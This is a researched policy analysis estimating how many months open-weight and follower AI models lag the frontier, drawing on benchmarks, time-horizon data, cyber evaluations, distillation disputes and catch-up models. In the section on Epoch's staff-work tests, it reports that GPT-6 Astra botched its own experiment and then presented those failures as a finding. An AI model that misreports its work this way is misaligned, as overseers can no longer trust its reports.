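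SemiAnalysis instead divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and measures how long an open model took to pass the closed model that opened each era, using tests that people cared about at the time. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to pass OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with every era, but it compares only one or two pairs of models per era, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is well short of half. The leading models have also improved by the time an open model passes the one that opened an era. The measure is still useful for norms about a new kind of capability, such as the first agents people trusted to work alone, because the time available to set such a norm begins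 with the first model that has the capability.

### Public and private tests

A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score faster than the ability the test is meant to measure. If followers do this more than leaders, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. Private tests, whose owners keep the questions secret, are harder to prepare for.

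CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two models are close on familiar public tests, and most of the difference comes from a few others:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
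|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing real software bugs (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Moving programs to another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI, an American agency, says that it committed to its list of tests in advance, which would make it harder to select those on which a Chinese model does badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. Only two of the nine tests were held out, so the eight-month estimate depends heavily on a small number of tasks. CAISI has not published a comparable general evaluation of the Kimi K3 family. Its joint report with the British testers covers only cyber capabilities, where Kimi K3 was well below the best models.

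The comparison of 17 benchmarks found a similar result using more tests. For each test, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so, usually for scores five percentage points apart. About 110 such measurements showed open models 8–10 months behind on eight private tests and 4–6 months behind on nine public ones. The lag had grown on both groups of tests since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, whereas SemiAnalysis found that catching up was getting faster.

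Private tests also have flaws, most of which make the lag look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score. They also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and this could have inflated closed models' scores. Eight to ten months is therefore better read as an upper limit on the lag in general capability than as the true lag that public tests fail to show.

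### One model on three indices

Estimates of how far behind Kimi K3 was in July 2026 differed by a factor of three or four, depending on the index. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it scored between Claude Opus 4.8, launched 49 days before it, and Claude Fable 5, launched 37 days before. On the Progress Index, Raschka found a lag of 95 days, counted from the release of the weights rather than the announcement. On Epoch's index, a preliminary score calculated by scaling01 placed it between two OpenAI models that were 133 and 161 days old.

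The reason is that Kimi K3 was very good at some things and mediocre at others. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that voters preferred its web pages to those of every other model tested, the first time a Chinese model had led that ranking. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. The Intelligence Index favoured Kimi because agent and coding tasks made up 58% of it at the time.

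scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because nobody sets its weights by hand and because it takes the difficulty of each test into account. That is a good argument if the aim is to measure general capability. For the approval norm it is less convincing. Customers who want an agent without approval steps want it to do office work or write software, and few of them need research mathematics. scaling01 in fact describes the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, so the shorter lag may be closer to what those customers experience. For the sign-off norm, which concerns AI that does research, the longer lag is probably the better guide.

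### Unreleased models and the cost of a score

All these figures count from the day a leading model became available, but its developer had it earlier. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although perhaps not in its final form. Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as about equally capable, launched 105 days later, on 9 June. For GPT-4, SemiAnalysis counts 218 days between the end of training and release.

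Whether to add the time that leaders hold models back before release depends on the norm. An estimate for the approval norm should leave it out, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. The sign-off norm governs how laboratories use AI internally, so for that norm a lag measured on public models understates the leaders' advantage by perhaps three or four months. Followers have unreleased models too, but probably hold them back for less time. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing accounts for about a month of the difference.

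A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use on the test. Models usually do better if they can generate more text before answering, since they can then try several approaches and check their work. The Progress Index shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, Kimi K3's published scores all came from tests at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens (the units of text that models process) than similar tests of Fable or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi's lag would be longer if the models had the same token allowance. thezvi estimated that Kimi was at least four months behind, and most likely six.

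Price can also change the measured lag, because a follower's tokens are often cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, and found that DeepSeek cost less to run on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A customer with a fixed budget in dollars might therefore see a shorter lag than one who compares the models token for token. CAISI controlled token budgets, which is fairer than letting each developer choose, but this may put a cheap model that needs more tokens to reason at a disadvantage.

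### Followers that keep their weights closed

Closed developers can stay out of an agreement too, and the scores in Epoch AI's data from May 2026 make it possible to apply Raschka's date rule to them as well:

| Model | Score and release date | Closed model that had already reached that score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark (closed) | 155.1, 8 April | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 62 days |
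| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 156.2, 16 April | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 56 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (open) | 151.6, 20 April | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | At least 153 days |

Meta was about two months behind and the best open model at least five. Even Anthropic, a core member of the leading group, was eight weeks behind Google by this measure. Lags this small are hard to distinguish from zero, because the plausible range for Muse Spark's score runs from 151 to 164, which is wider than the gaps between most models released that spring.

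The lead among closed developers also changes hands often. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* applies the same calculation to OpenAI and Anthropic and charts how far each OpenAI model was ahead of or behind Anthropic. SemiAnalysis found that the two companies have released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Google's position has been even less stable. In July, scaling01 found that Google's trend on the Intelligence Index was already below the Chinese developers' trend, but by the first week of November a Google model topped a general ranking.

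Leading developers have until open models catch up only if every closed developer near the frontier keeps the norm. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed on the approval norm but Meta did not, customers who disliked it could get a comparable agent from Meta within about two months, regardless of what Moonshot did.

### A range for December 2026

For general capability, a defensible estimate is that the best open-weight model is three to eight months behind the best model on sale, most likely about five. The lower end is Raschka's result, which favours the follower because it uses the date rule that gives the shorter lag and shows every model at its highest effort. The upper end is CAISI's result, which is also the low end of the range from private tests. Estimates above eight months rely on data from before Kimi K3 and on private tests that probably exaggerate the lag.

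The central figure of about five months is a rough conversion from the Progress Index to Epoch's index. Counted from the day its weights were due, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index and 144 to 172 days behind on Epoch's, or 1.5 to 1.8 times as far. If the same ratio holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag of 93 days on the Progress Index is equivalent to 140 to 170 days on Epoch's. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from one model, whose score on Epoch's index was preliminary. But narrower tests from the autumn point to the upper half of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

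The next closed developer is at most about two months behind. Measuring against the leaders' internal models adds three or four months to either figure.

The range describes gaps that followers have already closed, but the window depends on how long they will take to match what the leaders have now, a distinction scaling01 rightly makes. In July scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement on 7 April, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. On 4 November, only seven months after the announcement, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index. Moonshot does better on that index than on the one scaling01 used, so the forecast may still prove correct on scaling01's index. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that the next gap will be as long as a fitted trend suggests.

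### Checking a claim about the lag

The following questions expose most of the ways in which a published lag can mislead.

1. Who is behind whom? "Open", "Chinese" and "American open" models are different followers. On 3 December the best Chinese and the best American open model were almost three months apart.
2. Is the figure in units of time? *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap in performance fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. Nobody can convert that into months without knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising.
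3. On which day does the count end? A lag at announcement, at the release of the weights, today, and on average can differ by months for the same model.
4. Who chose the tests, and could developers have trained for them? For DeepSeek V4 Pro the answer made the difference between two months and eight.
5. What would another index show, and which of them is closer to the work that the norm covers?
6. Does the leader's clock start when its model went on sale or when its staff could first use it?
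7. How much computing could each model spend on a task, and at what price?
8. How close must the follower come to count as having caught up?
9. Did anyone measure the lag, or did they extrapolate it? Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, predicted the exact day on which an open model would reach the frontier. On that day Raschka found the best one 93 days behind.

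## Checking the lag on long tasks done without supervision

The estimate of three to eight months is for general capability. Customers who dislike the approval norm want an agent they can leave alone for hours, and a follower may be further behind in building one than its index score suggests.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a leading model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, a follower gets it right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job. A test of single steps would show the two models one percentage point apart. On a 100-step job, the leader would succeed about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the follower about 13% (0.98^100). The leader has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, while the follower has an even chance of finishing a 34-step job, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job a model can manage.

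Frequent human checks hide most of this difference. If a person checks the work every 20 steps and sends back any stretch that went wrong, the follower does each stretch 1.5 times on average and the leader 1.2 times. If the person checks only at the end, the follower needs an average of 7.5 attempts at the whole job and the leader 2.7. Removing supervision hurts the weaker model more, so a follower should be least competitive in unsupervised agents, the product a defector wants to sell.

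Unlike the agents in this calculation, real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, and their failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same independent risk, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. The calculation explains why a small difference in reliability can matter a great deal, but measuring how much it matters requires tests on long tasks.

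### What a time horizon measures

METR starts by finding out how long each of its tasks takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as CAISI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

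Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained, mostly in software, and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. METR compares the tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project.

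The 50% in the definition is far below the success rate most people would accept from an agent they don't watch. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a task of about half a minute. METR does not publish horizons at 99%, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But someone who lets an agent send emails without checking them wants roughly that level of reliability. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% do. If so, a lag in months measured at 50% also applies at high reliability, although the tasks are much shorter.

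METR has published much better data on closed models than on open ones. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The last open-weight model in its updates up to then is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its horizon is about an hour, roughly the same as that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. In an earlier evaluation, METR found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models about level with the frontier of late 2024. Both comparisons suggest a longer lag than the general indices did, but both are old, and METR has to run open models through outside hosts, which can lower the models' scores.

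### Mozilla's estimate of the open–closed ratio

In September 2026 Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they could complete. It estimated that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long, and that task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

The ratio follows from the lag and the closed models' doubling time. If closed models double their horizon every D months, their horizon L months ago was smaller than today's by a factor of 2^(L/D). A follower with a lag of L months is where the closed models were then, so

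ratio = 2^(L/D) = 2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

With a closed-model horizon of 12 hours, the open-model horizon is just under seven hours. To see what this gap means in practice, one can put both horizons into METR's formula with the steepness of GPT-5's curve (β is about 0.81), although the steepness may differ for newer models.

| Human time for the task | Closed model, 12-hour horizon | Open model, 6.9-hour horizon |
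|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 83% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 39% |
| 24 hours | 36% | 27% |

These differences are smaller than the compounding calculation predicts. With a constant risk per step, the open model would finish the 12-hour task only 30% of the time. The table also contradicts Mozilla's interpretation that both kinds of model can do jobs under eight hours and neither can do jobs over twelve. Even the closed model fails about three in ten of the four-hour tasks, and there is no length at which one kind of model suddenly becomes usable and the other doesn't.

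The estimate of 4.4 months deserves only moderate trust. Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction, and its doubling time for closed models is longer than METR's. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With those doubling times, a lag of 4.4 months would mean a ratio of 2.0 or 2.8, respectively. If the ratio of 1.74 is right instead, the lag is 3.4 or 2.3 months.

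Another problem is that the lag can't stay at 4.4 months, because Mozilla's trends for open and closed models have different doubling times. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. The same trends put the lag at 8.5 months in November 2025, close to what METR's result for Kimi K2 Thinking implies. The 4.4 months may therefore be partly a projection from older open models, not a measurement of those released in 2026.

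The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while changing doubling times by less than 10%. Such an error would shift the horizons of open and closed models together, so their ratio would barely change.

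Errors that affect only the longest horizons distort the estimated lag more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its model had lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. A 20% cut to the leader's horizon alone would shorten the lag by 1.8 months at Mozilla's doubling time.

The faster doubling time for open models may also be partly due to measuring progress by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A group of models that crossed the range below 30 minutes during the fitted period will seem to have improved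 faster than it did, and open models crossed that range later than closed ones.

### Cybersecurity, where the tests are best

Cybersecurity is the best-studied field for comparing open and closed agents, because governments want to know how long defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

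AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. The second was a "range", a simulated company network in which the agent has to plan and carry out a whole operation by itself. The one AISI describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

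| Open model | Lag on the 70 narrow tasks | Lag on the 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6) | Just under 7 months (level with Claude Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months (level with Claude Opus 4.5) | More than 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

This is the cleanest available evidence on whether followers do worse on long tasks, because the same institute tested the same models in the same field. Both open models were two to three months further behind when they had to keep working without supervision. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on the range until step 11 and then stalled, much as one would expect of a model that is nearly as good at individual steps but less able to sustain a long plan.

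AISI treats the range as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't sustain a long task or because it lacked the skill for one step. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The open models were also cheaper, with a full run costing $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude Opus model. One Claude run costs nearly as much as two GLM-5.2 runs, but a second run helps only if the first failed by bad luck.

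Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag is slightly longer, at six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives this estimate for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, based on a version of Epoch's index that uses only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had already reached 171. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

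AISI and Epoch measured the lag differently, so their results don't show that it grew between July and October. AISI counted the time between two models' releases, while Epoch counted back from the middle of October. CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the model had been out for at least a month by then. Counting to 17 September instead gives a lag of five to six months, well inside AISI's range. Epoch's index also combines tests of different lengths, so it is better evidence about cybersecurity overall than about long unsupervised work.

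Developers may have less time to set norms for a new kind of ability than the lag in scores suggests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can autonomously do the kind of work that Mythos Preview was the first to do. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning about open rivals. GLM-5.3 is also still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. Both findings can be true, because a follower can acquire an ability before it matches the leader's performance.

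### Equal scores and unequal usefulness

*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and has followed open models closely, gives examples from use in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026). Open models cope less well with long contexts, and their users have to reset the agent more often than users of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Extra resets may matter little to a person at the keyboard, but they are a problem on unsupervised tasks because nobody is there to reset the agent.

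Lambert attributes the lag to training data. Developers now improve agents largely by letting them practise in simulated work environments with automatic grading. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Followers can therefore do well on work with established tests, such as coding, and still lag in newer areas such as accounting or law. The leaders may also be able to train on feedback from millions of real sessions with their own coding agents. This is one well-informed observer's account, and he admits that the qualities he describes are hard to measure.

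Some of Mozilla's figures fit the account. Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 against 88.8. But on professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. An agent builds up a long record as it works, so this weakness should matter more on longer jobs. Developers ran most of these tests themselves.

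Lambert doesn't think open models are a different class of product. After Kimi K3 came out, Interconnects ranked it third for peak performance, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of closed models from SpaceXAI and Meta.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to what a customer would want from an unsupervised agent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing a chart, writing a short research article and planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt without help. Human graders judged the results by the standards for Epoch's employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and every piece of work would have needed revision or been unusable. In one case GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment,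 so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. According to Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, on which the leading closed models did best.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's general index, yet GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff's work, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. This shows how much models with similar index scores can differ on real work, but it doesn't measure the lag of open models, because both models are closed. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra was at the level that Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, ten weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. With so few tasks, some of the 17 points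 may be due to chance, especially since the previous pair of models had tied.

Like Kimi K3, the leading closed models are uneven across subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall when it came out, but three points behind on software engineering. Customers who wanted a coding agent would have found Fable 5.1 more capable, despite its lower overall rank.

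It is too early to measure a lag on work that depends heavily on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks added to METR's tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Leading developers' models can't yet do this work unaided, so the window for setting a norm about it has not opened. This matters most for the sign-off norm, which covers some of the same decisions about what research to do.

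### How many months to add

For tasks that take an agent hours, it is reasonable to add two months to the general lag, with a range of zero to three. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of 4.4 months, close to the four months Epoch AI found on its general index, so it supports almost no addition. AISI's comparison supports adding two to three months, and I give it the most weight because it holds the models and the subject fixed.

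 Epoch's tests on its staff's work suggest that two months can easily disappear inside a tied score.

The central estimate of open models' lag on long unsupervised work therefore rises from about five months to about seven. The lower end stays at three months because the correction could be zero. The upper end rises from eight months to about ten. Adding the full three months would count part of the same weakness twice, because the eight-month figure comes from CAISI's tests, which already include demanding work such as moving whole programs to another language.

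The lag needs no correction for short, well-defined jobs, such as reordering printer ink or answering a routine email, because the agent doesn't have to sustain a plan for hours. The approval norm covers both actions, so leading developers have less time to set that norm for simple errands than for agents that run a project overnight.

Adjusting the lag for long tasks is harder with closed followers, because neither AISI nor Mozilla measured them separately. Meta, for example, is at most about two months behind on a general index, but on long tasks it could be level with the leaders or four months behind.

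## Projecting how the lag will change

In December 2026, followers lag leading developers by about five months in general capability and seven months on long unsupervised work. If a norm takes two years to settle, the lag in 2028 will matter too, so estimating how long leaders have to set norms also requires a forecast. The usual method is to extend the trend in past lags, but one public forecast made this way has already failed. It is safer to start with why followers stay close, and then consider which of those reasons could change.

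### How followers keep up with fewer chips

Followers have far less computing power than the leaders. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. If a leader's computing power doubles every six months, a developer with a fifth of it has what the leader had 14 months ago, and one with a tenth has what the leader had 20 months ago. Yet CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind, and Moonshot is closer. The shares are rough and the doubling time is an assumption, but something other than chips is probably helping the followers.

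Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, asks whether diminishing returns explain why followers stay close to the leaders. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Under the same law, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the errors. Diminishing returns therefore explain why scores are close together, but they can't explain why the lag in months is short, because the leaders faced the same diminishing returns.

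As chips improve and developers find more efficient algorithms, a follower with a fixed budget can train a more capable model each year. Leaders get the same savings and also increase their spending. If efficiency triples each year and a leader also triples its spending, the leader's effective computing power grows ninefold while the fixed-budget follower's triples. The follower then falls another six months behind every year. Falling costs eventually let followers afford today's capability, but the lag holds steady only if their spending grows as fast as the leaders'.

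Followers also use ideas that others discovered. Lambert describes Chinese developers building openly on one another's methods, and Silicon Valley employees sharing technical secrets with friends after work. Engineers who change jobs take their know-how with them. These channels are hard to measure, and Lambert offers no figure for them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* attributes much of China's progress to algorithms that Americans discovered and to distillation, but does not separate their contributions.

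### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model answers many prompts, and a weaker "student" model learns to imitate the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method widely used and legitimate, since developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

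The accusations grew during the year. In June, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported, the company accused operators linked to Alibaba. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
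| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts show that the campaigns were large, but not how much the student models learned. According to Anthropic, most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning already distilled material. Moonshot had less than a sixth as many exchanges as Alibaba, yet its Kimi models lead the open field, so volume alone does not explain the ranking. Moonshot may have drawn on other teacher models, though. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

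Most of the replies have come from people other than the accused companies. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, covered the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". On 8 September several US agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the allegations were groundless, that developers everywhere distil models, including American ones, and that China would retaliate against any measures.

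In July, independent researchers had objected more specifically that they saw no evidence of Moonshot distilling Kimi K3, and some had pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September figures partly address this objection, although only Anthropic can check the records behind them. Many of the exchanges also probably came too late to shape Kimi K3, because they date from May to July and Moonshot announced the model in July.

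It remains unclear how many months distillation takes off the lag. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Dario Amodei, who has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, wrote in a July statement for Anthropic that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal. Lambert, who champions open models, agrees that it probably accounts for a large part of the catching up, but in February he expected it to matter less as developers shifted to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The summer's campaigns suggest that developers have adapted distillation to that shift. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and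 that Zhipu used it to write tasks and grade answers.

It is reasonable to conclude that distillation helps followers considerably and that nobody can yet quantify how much. Distillation may also be hard to stop. Anthropic added protections against it to Fable 5.1 in September, and two months later Moonshot released a model at about the same level. This early evidence is weak because Moonshot could have collected its data before the protections were added or from another company's models.

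### What happens if the leaders stop

A follower that learns from the leaders loses a source of progress when they stop advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes this with a simple model, in which *G* is the capability gap between the leader and the follower. Each month, the follower gains *a* units of capability from its own research and closes a share *δ* of the gap through diffusion, which covers distillation, published ideas and anything else it learns from the leader.

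If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero. This happens when e^(−δt) = 1 / (1 + δG₀/a), so the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG₀/a).

If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, both were moving at a + δG₀, so the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Catching up takes longer than this lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes, until only the follower's own research is left.

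To illustrate the slowdown, suppose one unit of capability is the progress the leader made each month before the halt, so a six-month lag is a gap of six units. With a = 0.20 and δ = 13.3%, the follower also advanced one unit a month before the halt, and about 80% of its progress came from diffusion.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
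| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan's model assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which Gan calls illustrative. Both come from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The model calculates how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion for both numbers to hold. This share is very sensitive to the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time, it is 94% for a lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight.

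Someone with a view about diffusion can run the calculation the other way. If s is the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, the catch-up time is −ln(1 − s)/s times the lag. For the five-month lag of open-weight models, this gives:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 50% | 6.9 months |
| 80% | 10 months |
| 94% | 15 months |

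The evidence on distillation and shared ideas isn't enough to tell which row is right, so today's open developers could take about seven to 15 months to catch up.

The simple formula keeps the follower's own research at a constant speed. Gan's full version allows that research to accelerate, and gives the same 12 months when δ is 10.6%. It also covers a long pause in which the leader and the follower both stop developing stronger models but keep installing chips. The gap stays the same during the pause, but a follower that secretly restarts has more computing power than before. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that restarts after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that restarts after two years catches up in 5.7. The simple formula gives similar results, 8.2 and 5.1 months, if *a* is doubled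 for the one-year pause and quadrupled for the two-year pause. A long pause therefore reduces the leader's safety margin even when everybody complies.

### Which measure a norm needs

The approval norm lets the leaders keep improving their models, so its window still depends on the capability lag. The window for a pace norm that halts development depends instead on the catch-up time, which is about twice the lag if Gan's inputs are correct.

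Most pace norms would slow development without stopping it. Gan covers this case by letting the leader advance at a constant speed v. The gap then settles at (v − a)/δ, which corresponds to a lag of (v − a)/(δv) months. With the numbers from the worked example, a change in the leader's speed eventually has these effects:

| Leader's speed | Lag it settles at | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
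|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Unchanged | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Twice as fast | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |

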